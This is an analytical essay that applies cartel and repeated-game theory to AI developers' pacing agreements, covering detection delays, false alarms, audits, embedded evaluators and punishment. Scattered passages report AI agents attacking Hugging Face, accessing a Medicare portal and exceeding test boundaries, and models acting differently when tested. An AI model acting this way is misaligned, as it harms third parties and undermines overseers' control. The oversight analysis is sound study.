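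Secret price cuts are hard to detect because sellers rarely see what their rivals charge, and customers' reports are unreliable. Stigler noted that customers invent offers to test sellers, and that they learn to keep quiet about a real discount if talking about it makes the seller withdraw it. A firm therefore has to watch who buys from whom, because a secret price cut is worthwhile only if it wins business, and some of that business comes from rivals.

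But customers also leave for ordinary reasons, so Stigler calculated how many customers a cheating firm could take before its rivals' losses looked too large to be chance. In one example, 100 customers buy from firms of equal size, and 90 per cent normally stay with their supplier from one round to the next. The cheat can safely take business worth 4 to 6 per cent of its own sales from each rival, however many rivals it has. Its total gain therefore rises from about 4 per cent with one rival to 12 per cent with two, 22 per cent with four and 49 per cent with nine.

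In a larger group, each firm also has more suspects when its sales fall. If the nine rivals pool their figures, they can see that the same firm has gained from all of them, and the cheat's undetected gain drops to about 29 per cent. Stigler warned that one of the firms supplying the figures might itself be cheating.

New customers are harder to track because they have no previous supplier who would notice losing them. If ten new customers join the existing 100 in each round, a firm that cheats can win extra new business undetected, worth 6 per cent of its sales in a group of two and 17 per cent in a group of ten, even when its rivals share information. Sales figures would therefore be a poor way to detect cheating in a market growing as fast as AI.

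Sales figures would also be a poor guide to compliance with a pacing agreement, because secret development work may not affect sales until the developer releases a model. Stigler expected a cartel with weak enforcement to set its price only slightly above the competitive level, or to cover only the sales it could police. Developers could similarly agree to a mild limit, or limit only what outsiders can see, such as releases.

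Stigler called his evidence on the number of firms fairly favourable to his theory, but not strong support for it. Among 345 American radio stations, advertising rates were only about 0.7 per cent lower where a county had 10 per cent more stations. Across 17 industries, profits were unrelated to concentration below roughly the level of an industry with four equal firms.

### Cheating or bad luck?

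A firm that accuses a rival too soon may start a costly price war even though the rival hasn't cheated. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) explains that a cautious seller will average its sales over many weeks before it acts, and that it must wait longer if its sales normally vary more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one member of a group of *n* firms cheats and takes 6 units of sales a month, in equal parts from each of its rivals. Each rival's monthly sales also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. A rival acts once its total loss reaches two standard deviations of its total sales. After *t* months its loss is 6*t*/(*n* − 1) and the standard deviation is 3√*t*, so it acts after (*n* − 1)² months. That is one month in a group of two, four months in a group of three and 81 months in a group of ten.

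If the rivals add their figures together, the wait falls to *n* − 1 months, which is two months for three firms and nine for ten. The example assumes that chance affects each firm separately and to the same extent in every group. A small firm's sales probably vary by fewer units than a large firm's, so the wait would grow more slowly in practice.

### The longest delay an agreement can bear

As in the price model, a defector takes the whole market until the others find out, and after that no one earns anything. Let π be the industry's yearly profit under the agreement and *T* the number of years before the others find a defection. Let *r* be the yearly discount rate plus the yearly chance that the contest ends, perhaps because one developer gains a decisive lead.

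A developer that keeps the agreement receives π/*n* a year, which is worth π/(*nr*) today. A defector receives π a year for *T* years, which is worth π(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*. Keeping the agreement pays if 1/*n* ≥ 1 − e^(−*rT*), which is the same as

*T* ≤ −ln(1 − 1/*n*)/*r*.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the equivalent condition for two firms in discrete time. If a firm can gain from cheating for *T* periods, δ must be at least (1/2)^(1/*T*).

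Members may also discover a defection at a random time, for instance through a surprise inspection. If the yearly rate of discovery is λ, defection is worth π/(*r* + λ), and the agreement holds if the average lag, 1/λ, is at most 1/((*n* − 1)*r*). The table gives both limits for *r* = 0.5.

| Developers | Longest fixed lag, in months | Longest average lag if discovery is random, in months |
|---|---|---|
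| 2 | 17 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

So three developers could tolerate a violation that stays hidden for most of a year, but ten would have to find it within three months. These limits depend heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. If *r* were 0.1, ten developers could tolerate a lag of just over a year. If it were 1, three developers could tolerate only about five months.

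The formula also assumes that a defector takes every customer, which would be hard to hide. If a defector gets only half the industry's profit, the limit rises from 10 to 26 months for three developers and from 2.5 to 5.4 months for ten. Punishment may be milder than the formula assumes. If a defector that took the whole market can later recover half its former profit, the limit falls from 10 to 5.4 months for three developers and from 2.5 to 1.3 months for ten. The formula also leaves out any danger the defector creates for itself, which would raise the limit, and any chance that its secret work gives it a permanent lead, which would lower it.

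A defector keeps gaining after it is discovered until its rivals respond, so *T* has to include their response time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements between states that rely on restrictions built into AI chips. If one side has secretly prepared ways around the restrictions, the other may need longer to disable them on its own chips after it discovers the violation, and the defector's lead grows in the meantime. For three developers with a limit of 10 months, a violation that takes six months to find leaves less than four months for the response.

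Rivals may also have to wait for a chance to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion between suppliers. Larger, less frequent contracts gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting the others, who then had to wait longer to retaliate. If developers compete mainly through one major release a year, they may be just as slow to retaliate.

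Sufficiently patient players can cooperate even when detection is delayed. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows this for players who learn about one another's conduct after random delays, or sometimes never. They cooperate by waiting for the relevant information before they respond. This fits the formula, in which the permitted lag grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. The result is less reassuring for developers that expect the contest to end soon.

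### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that has to police itself when demand is uncertain. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that a firm sold too much or that demand was weak.

If cartel members ignored low prices, each could cheat and blame weak demand. So when the price falls too far, they compete openly for a while and then return to the agreement. This threat deters everyone from cheating, so the members know that weak demand caused the low price. Even a successful cartel still has to break down from time to time, because cheating would become profitable if members let low prices go unpunished.

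Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version with two firms, in which demand sometimes vanishes for a period and a firm without sales can't tell whether its rival has undercut it. The table extends their equations to larger groups and gives the shortest price war that deters cheating, assuming a δ of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance in each period that demand vanishes.

| Firms | Length of price war, in periods | Share of all periods spent in price wars |
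|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 8 | 44% |
| 5 | 21 | 68% |
| 6 or more | No length is enough | |

If detection were immediate and certain, the same δ would support an agreement among ten firms. Bad luck in one period out of ten reduces the maximum to five firms, which would spend most of their time fighting.

For AI developers, the equivalent of a price war is a period of racing. A cartel can go back to its old price when a price war ends, but developers can't easily undo the progress they made during a race. A false alarm could therefore do more lasting damage to a pacing agreement than to a cartel.

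### How false alarms add up

Suppose an inspector examines every developer each quarter and wrongly reports a violation in 5 per cent of inspections. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n developers, which is 14 per cent for three developers and 40 per cent for ten. Over a year, the chance is 46 per cent for three and 87 per cent for ten.

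If any alarm ended the agreement for good, at most four developers could sustain it. Like the chance that the market ends, the chance of a false alarm in each period would have to be below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of developers. That chance is 19 per cent with four developers, which is below the limit of 25 per cent, but 23 per cent with five, which is above the limit of 20 per cent.

The inspector could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before reporting a violation, but it would then miss more real violations. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 1.5 per cent per inspection would lower the chance of at least one false alarm among ten developers to 14 per cent. If a violation shifts the evidence by two standard deviations, the inspector catches it 64 per cent of the time under the looser standard and 44 per cent under the stricter one. The average number of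 inspections needed to find a defector rises from 1.6 to 2.3, so the defector has longer to profit.

A second inspection after each alarm would help more. If the two inspections erred independently, the chance of a confirmed false alarm among ten developers would fall from 40 to 2.5 per cent. But the second inspection would also take time, and an inspector that misread the evidence once may misread it again.

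Much of the damage from false alarms comes from punishing everybody for one member's violation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a group that learns only whether anyone has defected. If that signal is always correct, it can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because it detects every defection. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to defect by accident, a member of a group of ten has a 37 per cent chance of being punished because another member appeared to defect. In a group of 100 the chance is over 99 per cent, so a member's own behaviour makes almost no difference to whether it is punished.

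Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, with such errors, the amount of information a group needs grows in proportion to its size. They also find that collective punishment can hold a large group together only if its members are extraordinarily patient. Large groups therefore need accurate information about each member, and penalties that fall only on the violator. Their example is a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors each producer's sales and can have a violator's premises searched and its syrup impounded.

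*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a similar result for large groups in which one member's conduct barely changes what the others observe. Repeated interaction then allows hardly any more cooperation than a single round would. Both papers are about what happens as groups become very large, so neither shows that ten developers are too many.

### A shared inspector

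Developers could each monitor all the others, but the number of pairs rises from 3 with three developers to 15 with six and 45 with ten. A shared inspector needs only one relationship with each developer. Rivals may also be more willing to show their work to an outsider than to one another.

A shared inspector reduces the number of judgments that can go wrong. Without one, each developer in a group of ten would have to judge the other nine, making 90 judgments in all. If each judgment had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. In practice the developers would see much of the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the advantage of a shared inspector would be smaller. A careless or biased inspector can also mislead the whole group.

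A shared inspector does not remove the disadvantage of size. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that random audits are close to the best use of limited information. With an *r* of 0.5, the limit on the average lag requires a random audit of each developer about once a year in a group of three and 4.5 times a year in a group of ten, even if audits never miss a violation. That is a total of three audits a year for the smaller group and 45 for the larger one. If each audit has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 14 per cent for three developers and 90 per cent for ten.

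Nuclear inspectors have faced the same trade-offs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the goals that an advisory group proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1977. The group proposed figures for the amount of nuclear material that matters, the time allowed for detecting its diversion, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. AI developers would need to agree on equivalents of all four figures. The first may be the hardest to set, because AI capability has no agreed unit comparable to the weight of plutonium.

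## How developers could detect a rival's secret defection

How soon rivals discover a defection depends first on what the developers have promised. Rivals will find out if a developer sells a model it promised to hold back, but a developer that promised not to let its AI systems do most of the work on their successors could break that promise for months before anyone outside noticed.

### How visible each kind of breach is

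A promise to hold back a release is the easiest to check, because customers and rivals notice a new model on the day it goes on sale. A release to a few selected customers may take longer to detect. The promise covers less than it seems to, because the developer can still use the model internally, and a strong model may be worth as much in the developer's own research as on the market.

A cap on training runs is harder to check. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and a large one uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Outsiders can see a developer's data centre and may be able to learn how much electricity it uses, but they can't see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

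Limits on using AI to build the next model are probably the hardest to check, because an AI system that writes code or runs experiments uses the same computers and files as the staff. In May 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating its own research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought one source of evidence, a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

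Anthropic had this much trouble even though it was trying to persuade outsiders. A rival with no access would find it far harder to show that a developer had crossed a limit. Developers would also need to define the limit. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it doesn't show who decided what to build.

If a developer skips a safety test it promised to run, there is no evidence for rivals to find. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders could not tell. An agreement can largely remove this doubt by requiring members to send their results to an auditor before each release and treating a missing report as a breach. The auditor still has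 to judge whether the tests were good enough.

| Commitment | First outside sign of a breach | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a release | The product itself, usually within days | Public access |
| Cap a training run | Chip purchases and power use, which are hard to interpret | Computing records or access to the data centre |
| Limit AI's part in building its successor | Faster progress, perhaps months later | Internal records and interviews with staff |
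| Carry out safety tests | No report where the agreement requires one | The results, and a chance to repeat some tests |

### Testing models from outside

Anyone who can use a model, including a rival, can test it. Within days of a release, testers can learn much of what the model can do and whether it refuses dangerous requests as its developer promised. An unexpectedly strong model might also suggest that its developer exceeded a training cap, although the developer might have found a better method instead.

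This evidence arrives late. If a developer began a forbidden training run in January and released the model in September, its rivals would have nothing to test for eight months. With the yearly rate *r* at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, three developers could tolerate a lag of about 10 months, which would leave them two months to respond. Ten developers could tolerate a lag of only 2.5 months.

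Testing models before release can reveal a defection sooner. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments that covered, among other areas, the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers and attack computer systems. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models exceeded the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test.

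Tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much beyond the specific settings tested. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as earlier research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found. Tests of a finished model are even less useful for checking how its developer made it.

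Testing a model before release reveals what the developer is about to sell, whereas testing a released model exposes few trade secrets because any customer could run the same test. Google DeepMind has looked for a technical way to avoid this exposure. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, these environments let a tester put confidential questions to a confidential model without either side giving its material to the other.

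### Chips, cloud services and electricity

Large training runs need so much equipment that a developer can't easily hide all of it. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI, some built into chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some reliant on people. The paper is about agreements between states, but companies could use many of the same methods.

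The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. The developer would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 140 megawatts throughout.

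Different companies could see different signs of a secret training run. A chip-maker knows who bought the chips, a cloud company knows which customer is renting them, and an electricity supplier can immediately see how much power they use. None of them can tell from these records alone what the chips are computing. A developer with a popular product may use as much power to serve its customers as a rival uses for a secret training run.

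Baker and colleagues discuss methods such as sensors that estimate how much computing a site is doing and devices that tap the network between its chips. Network traffic can help reveal training because chips that are training a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips that are answering separate questions. Another method is for the developer to keep a log of its computations and for an inspector to rerun a few segments to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, rerunning 60 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one. The inspector would also need an independent count of the chips to know whether the log is complete.

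Sensors and network taps could run continuously and might reveal a breach within days or weeks, but inspectors would first have to install them. Baker and colleagues also list open problems in verification. Computing records don't show progress that comes from better methods. If a developer learns to get the same capability from half the computation, it can stay under the cap and still move ahead.

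More detailed checks expose more trade secrets. A power reading reveals little, but rerunning a segment of training requires the developer's code and data, which rivals would want. Cloud records can also expose the business of customers outside the agreement. Inspectors could reduce both risks by working inside the data centre and taking away only their verdict.

### Staff and whistleblowers

Employees can see things that meters don't record, such as a plan to exceed a limit or an instruction to leave something out of a report. Some will know about a defection from the day it starts, and whether anyone else finds out depends on their willingness to speak.

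Suppose 50 employees know about a secret training run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 39 per cent a month, and the average wait is 2.5 months. That is just under the 2.7-month average wait that ten developers could tolerate when discovery is random. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the average wait rises to more than ten months, and the agreement could have at most three members. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because they watch what happens to their colleagues, and one dismissal could deter many of them at once.

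California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers to retaliate against employees for reporting a danger if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

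Breaking a private agreement with rivals doesn't by itself meet either condition. But the Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer wrote its pacing commitment into that framework, breaking the commitment would probably violate the Act, and a safety employee could report it with legal protection. An engineer on another team might not be protected under these provisions, which also don't list rivals or private evaluators among those an employee may report to.

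A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why this gap matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

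Developers can also learn about a rival's work when staff change jobs. A new recruit may know what the old employer was working on, and a rival that hires several people with the same specialism may be starting a new project. This information is often months old and hard to separate from rumour. It also comes mixed with trade secrets that the new employer may have no right to use, so it is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

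### Audits required by law

An auditor with legal powers can demand records that a developer would rather not show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that US legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. Such a law would also cover developers that would never volunteer for inspection.

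Regular audits can be slow to find a breach. If an auditor comes once a year, a breach that begins the day after a visit can go undetected for a year, which is too long for a group of three. Quarterly audits would reduce the maximum delay to three months, plus the time the auditor takes to reach a conclusion. A group of five could probably tolerate that delay, but a group of ten could not.

Auditors can also miss whatever the standard does not require a developer to record. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't meet on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. An auditor who can interview staff and choose which records to see is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but also learns more of the company's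 secrets.

Investigators can spend longer getting records than reading them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

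### What embedded evaluators may see and report

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would have them verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He calls them the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They can observe a training run as it happens, whereas an auditor might read about it months later.

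Anthropic has given the broadest access described so far. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

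METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a removal is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed text.

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights and is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which adds access similar to an employee's.

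OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. The table sets their first assignments beside the arrangements at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
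| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model behaviour, including under adversarial testing | Detailed terms still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
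| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

At OpenAI, METR can query versions of the model saved during its reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which it learns from rewards, and read the records of its behaviour. Apollo has a team of six there for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive code, datasets and training results, but that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable.

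By December 2026, embedded evaluators were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a first phase. The other signatories of the White House accord had promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord did not specify how, so a company can keep that promise without giving anyone the access that METR has at Anthropic.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. His most important point for a pacing agreement is that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A team could therefore spend months inside the company without being assigned to look for a defection. METR's right to report on Anthropic's practices comes closer to what an agreement would need.

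Publication rules can also slow detection. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against mistaken or careless remarks. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But if an employee told Apollo about a broken agreement, rivals might at first learn only that Apollo could not confirm something.

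At present, rivals learn what an evaluator has found when it publishes its report. If an evaluator found a breach in the first week of a four-month assessment and published at the end, rivals wouldn't learn of the breach for about four months. Ten developers couldn't tolerate a delay that long, and five would have little time left to respond. An agreement would work better if it let evaluators notify the other members as soon as they confirmed a breach and publish the report later.

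Six people also have a lot to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get much larger teams of examiners. AI agents add to the volume because each of their actions leaves a record. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that evaluators increasingly struggle to inspect these records and use other AI agents to search them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also used agents to search records. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

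Verifying a pacing agreement may take less work than a full safety assessment. Evaluators who only have to check whether a training run exceeded a cap can concentrate on a few records. To check AI's contribution to the next model, however, evaluators would still need to understand a large part of the company's work.

### Independence, confidentiality and who pays

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can favour one that is unlikely to embarrass it. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to limit this influence. They ask frontier companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. They also want evaluators to be able to speak privately to staff and go directly to the company's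 board, with protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unfavourable report.

Actual arrangements only partly meet these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

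An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for future access. METR and Redwood said that nobody had removed anything important to their conclusions on the Hugging Face attack. They also said that, in drafting and redacting the report, they had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. Under a safety agreement, members could pay into a common fund in advance and give up the right to dismiss an evaluator on their own. A law could do the same through a levy.

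Developers have reason to be cautious about outside evaluators, because someone who has watched one company train a model could carry valuable knowledge to another. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot in July and August 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied both of them and their computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

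This amount of secrecy may be acceptable when the aim is to repair a company's security. It would be a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals, because a summary won't do much to reassure the others if one party can secretly remove passages from it. But rivals don't need to know the secrets. In most cases, an evaluator could report only whether a member had kept to the limit and whether the evaluator had seen enough to judge.

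### One auditor for every member

A single auditor could apply the same definitions at every company and compare the members' records. It could work as quickly as embedded evaluators if it had a permanent team at each company. Whether competition law permits this is a separate question.

Developers currently fear that shared evaluators could leak their secrets. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under a strict version of that rule, ten developers would need ten evaluation organisations, which might disagree about what counts as a breach. A single shared auditor would avoid this problem, but it would hold every member's secrets, so one careless employee could do far more damage.

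METR keeps its team embedded at Anthropic separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. As a compromise, a shared auditor could put similarly separate teams in each company and have them send only their verdicts to a central office. The office would then find it harder to notice when two teams applied the same rule differently, so it would need some way to check their reasoning without seeing the companies' secrets.

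An auditor could also combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose power records have a 10 per cent chance of revealing a breach in any month, whistleblowers 20 per cent and an embedded team 30 per cent. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it is about 50 per cent a month. The average wait would be two months, compared with 3.3 months for the embedded team alone. With ten developers and an average limit of 2.7 months, the agreement could hold with all three sources but not with the embedded team alone. More sources would also produce more false alarms, so the auditor would have to check each alarm.

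### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

AI developers' records do not yet show how long a secret breach of a pacing agreement would stay hidden. The security incidents of 2026 offer a rough substitute for that evidence, but they were accidents that the developers involved had not promised one another to prevent.

According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Australian government received notice 84 days after an AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. Breaches during Google's tests took about four months to come to light.

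The table shows the largest group that could keep an agreement if defections stayed hidden as long as these events did. The group sizes come from the earlier lag formula, with the same assumptions.

| Incident | Delay | Largest group if *r* = 0.5 | Largest group if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | About a week | More than 100 | About 50 |
| Medicare portal | 84 days | 9 | 4 |
| Google's test breaches | About four months | 6 | 3 |

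The delays don't all measure the same thing, since the Hugging Face delay ends when the developer identified the cause and the Medicare delay ends when a government received notice. Three incidents are also too few to give a reliable average. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

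A deliberate breach would probably take longer to surface. Hugging Face had reason to investigate an attack on its own systems, but a secret training run harms nobody who would notice at the time. A developer may also report an accident voluntarily, while a defector would want to hide the breach. However, nobody was checking these companies for breaches of a pacing agreement, and evaluators who knew which limit to check might find a violation sooner than these figures suggest.

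With *r* at 0.5, the largest group would fall from nine developers to four if rivals needed another three months to respond after an 84-day delay.

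## What rivals can do to a developer that defects

The risk of being discovered deters a developer only if the other members would respond by making it lose more than it gained. If a breach brings a gain of *G*, the others discover it with probability *q*, and the defector then loses *L* from their response, the threat deters when *q* × *L* > *G*. For a developer that expects to gain $1 billion and has an even chance of escaping notice, the expected loss if the others find out must exceed $2 billion to deter the breach.

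The developer must also believe that its rivals will carry out their threat, which is usually to end cooperation and compete freely. Doing so lowers profits in a cartel, but in a safety agreement it also brings back the danger that the members joined to avoid, so they may prefer to forgive the defector.

### Why forgiveness is tempting

In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier figures, each of two developers gets 3 a round if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If δ is 0.8 and A races alone for one round, it gains 2. Under their agreement, both must then race for two rounds before they hold back again. A would lose 2 in each of those rounds, worth 2.88 at the time of the breach, so the threat is large enough to outweigh the gain.

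But B would lose exactly as much from the two rounds of racing. After the breach, A can propose that they skip the race and return to the agreement, which would benefit both. If A expects B to accept, it can take 5 now and still get 3 in every later round. A more dangerous race would increase the threatened loss but also make the threat harder to believe.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk after a breach are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them all. The standard theory of repeated games requires only that no single player would want to abandon the punishment, even if all of them would agree to abandon it. In that theory, the innocent player punishes the defector only because the defector would otherwise punish it for failing to do so, a circularity noted in a review of Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria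 in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989).

Other theorists think agreements are harder to set aside. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by de Marzo in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original terms, including the punishment. In a class of two-player games, sufficiently patient players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

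If a safety agreement let any innocent member insist on the penalty, a larger group would be less likely to forgive a defector. Suppose each innocent member has an independent 20 per cent chance of insisting. The chance that at least one does is 36 per cent in a group of three, which has two innocent members, and 87 per cent in a group of ten, which has nine. Under majority voting, the defector would need to persuade only some of the innocent members.

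### Punishments that do not hurt the innocent

Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that leaves the innocent player at least as well off as before and gives the defector less than it gets under the agreement, even if the defector makes its best reply. If A defects in the prisoner's dilemma, its punishment can be to hold back for a round while B races. A then gets 0 and B gets 5, so B has no reason to waive the punishment.

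A accepts the penance because refusing only delays its return to the agreement. If it races instead, it gets 1 rather than 0 that round but has to start the penance again. A single round of penance deters A if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 0.67, compared with 0.50 when both developers threaten to race forever. Farrell and Maskin report that van Damme showed a suitable punishment can remove this difference, but they call the prisoner's dilemma unusual in that respect.

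A developer that broke an AI agreement might make amends by stopping development until the others caught up. That would take away its lead, but every member would end up with a more capable model than the agreement allowed. If the defector instead withdrew the offending model and stopped using it internally, it would lose its lead and also reduce the danger.

Penance works less well when a defector can take the whole market. Farrell and Maskin study two patient firms that want to share the full cartel profit. If the firms compete on quantity, the defector can leave the market to its rival for a while. Any division of the profit that gives each firm more than one ninth can then survive renegotiation. If they compete on price, each firm needs almost a third, because the defector can undercut any fixed price at which its rival makes money. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any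 division that gave each of them something.

Rivals may be unable to credibly threaten to punish a developer that gets very little from the agreement. They would have to compete hard enough to push its profit even lower, which would reduce their own profits too.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in a proof by Farrell and Maskin and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that in nearly all two-player games, patient players have an efficient agreement that survives renegotiation. But a stricter test also rules out any agreement that the players could replace with a better one that survives renegotiation, and two very patient firms competing on price have no agreement that passes it.

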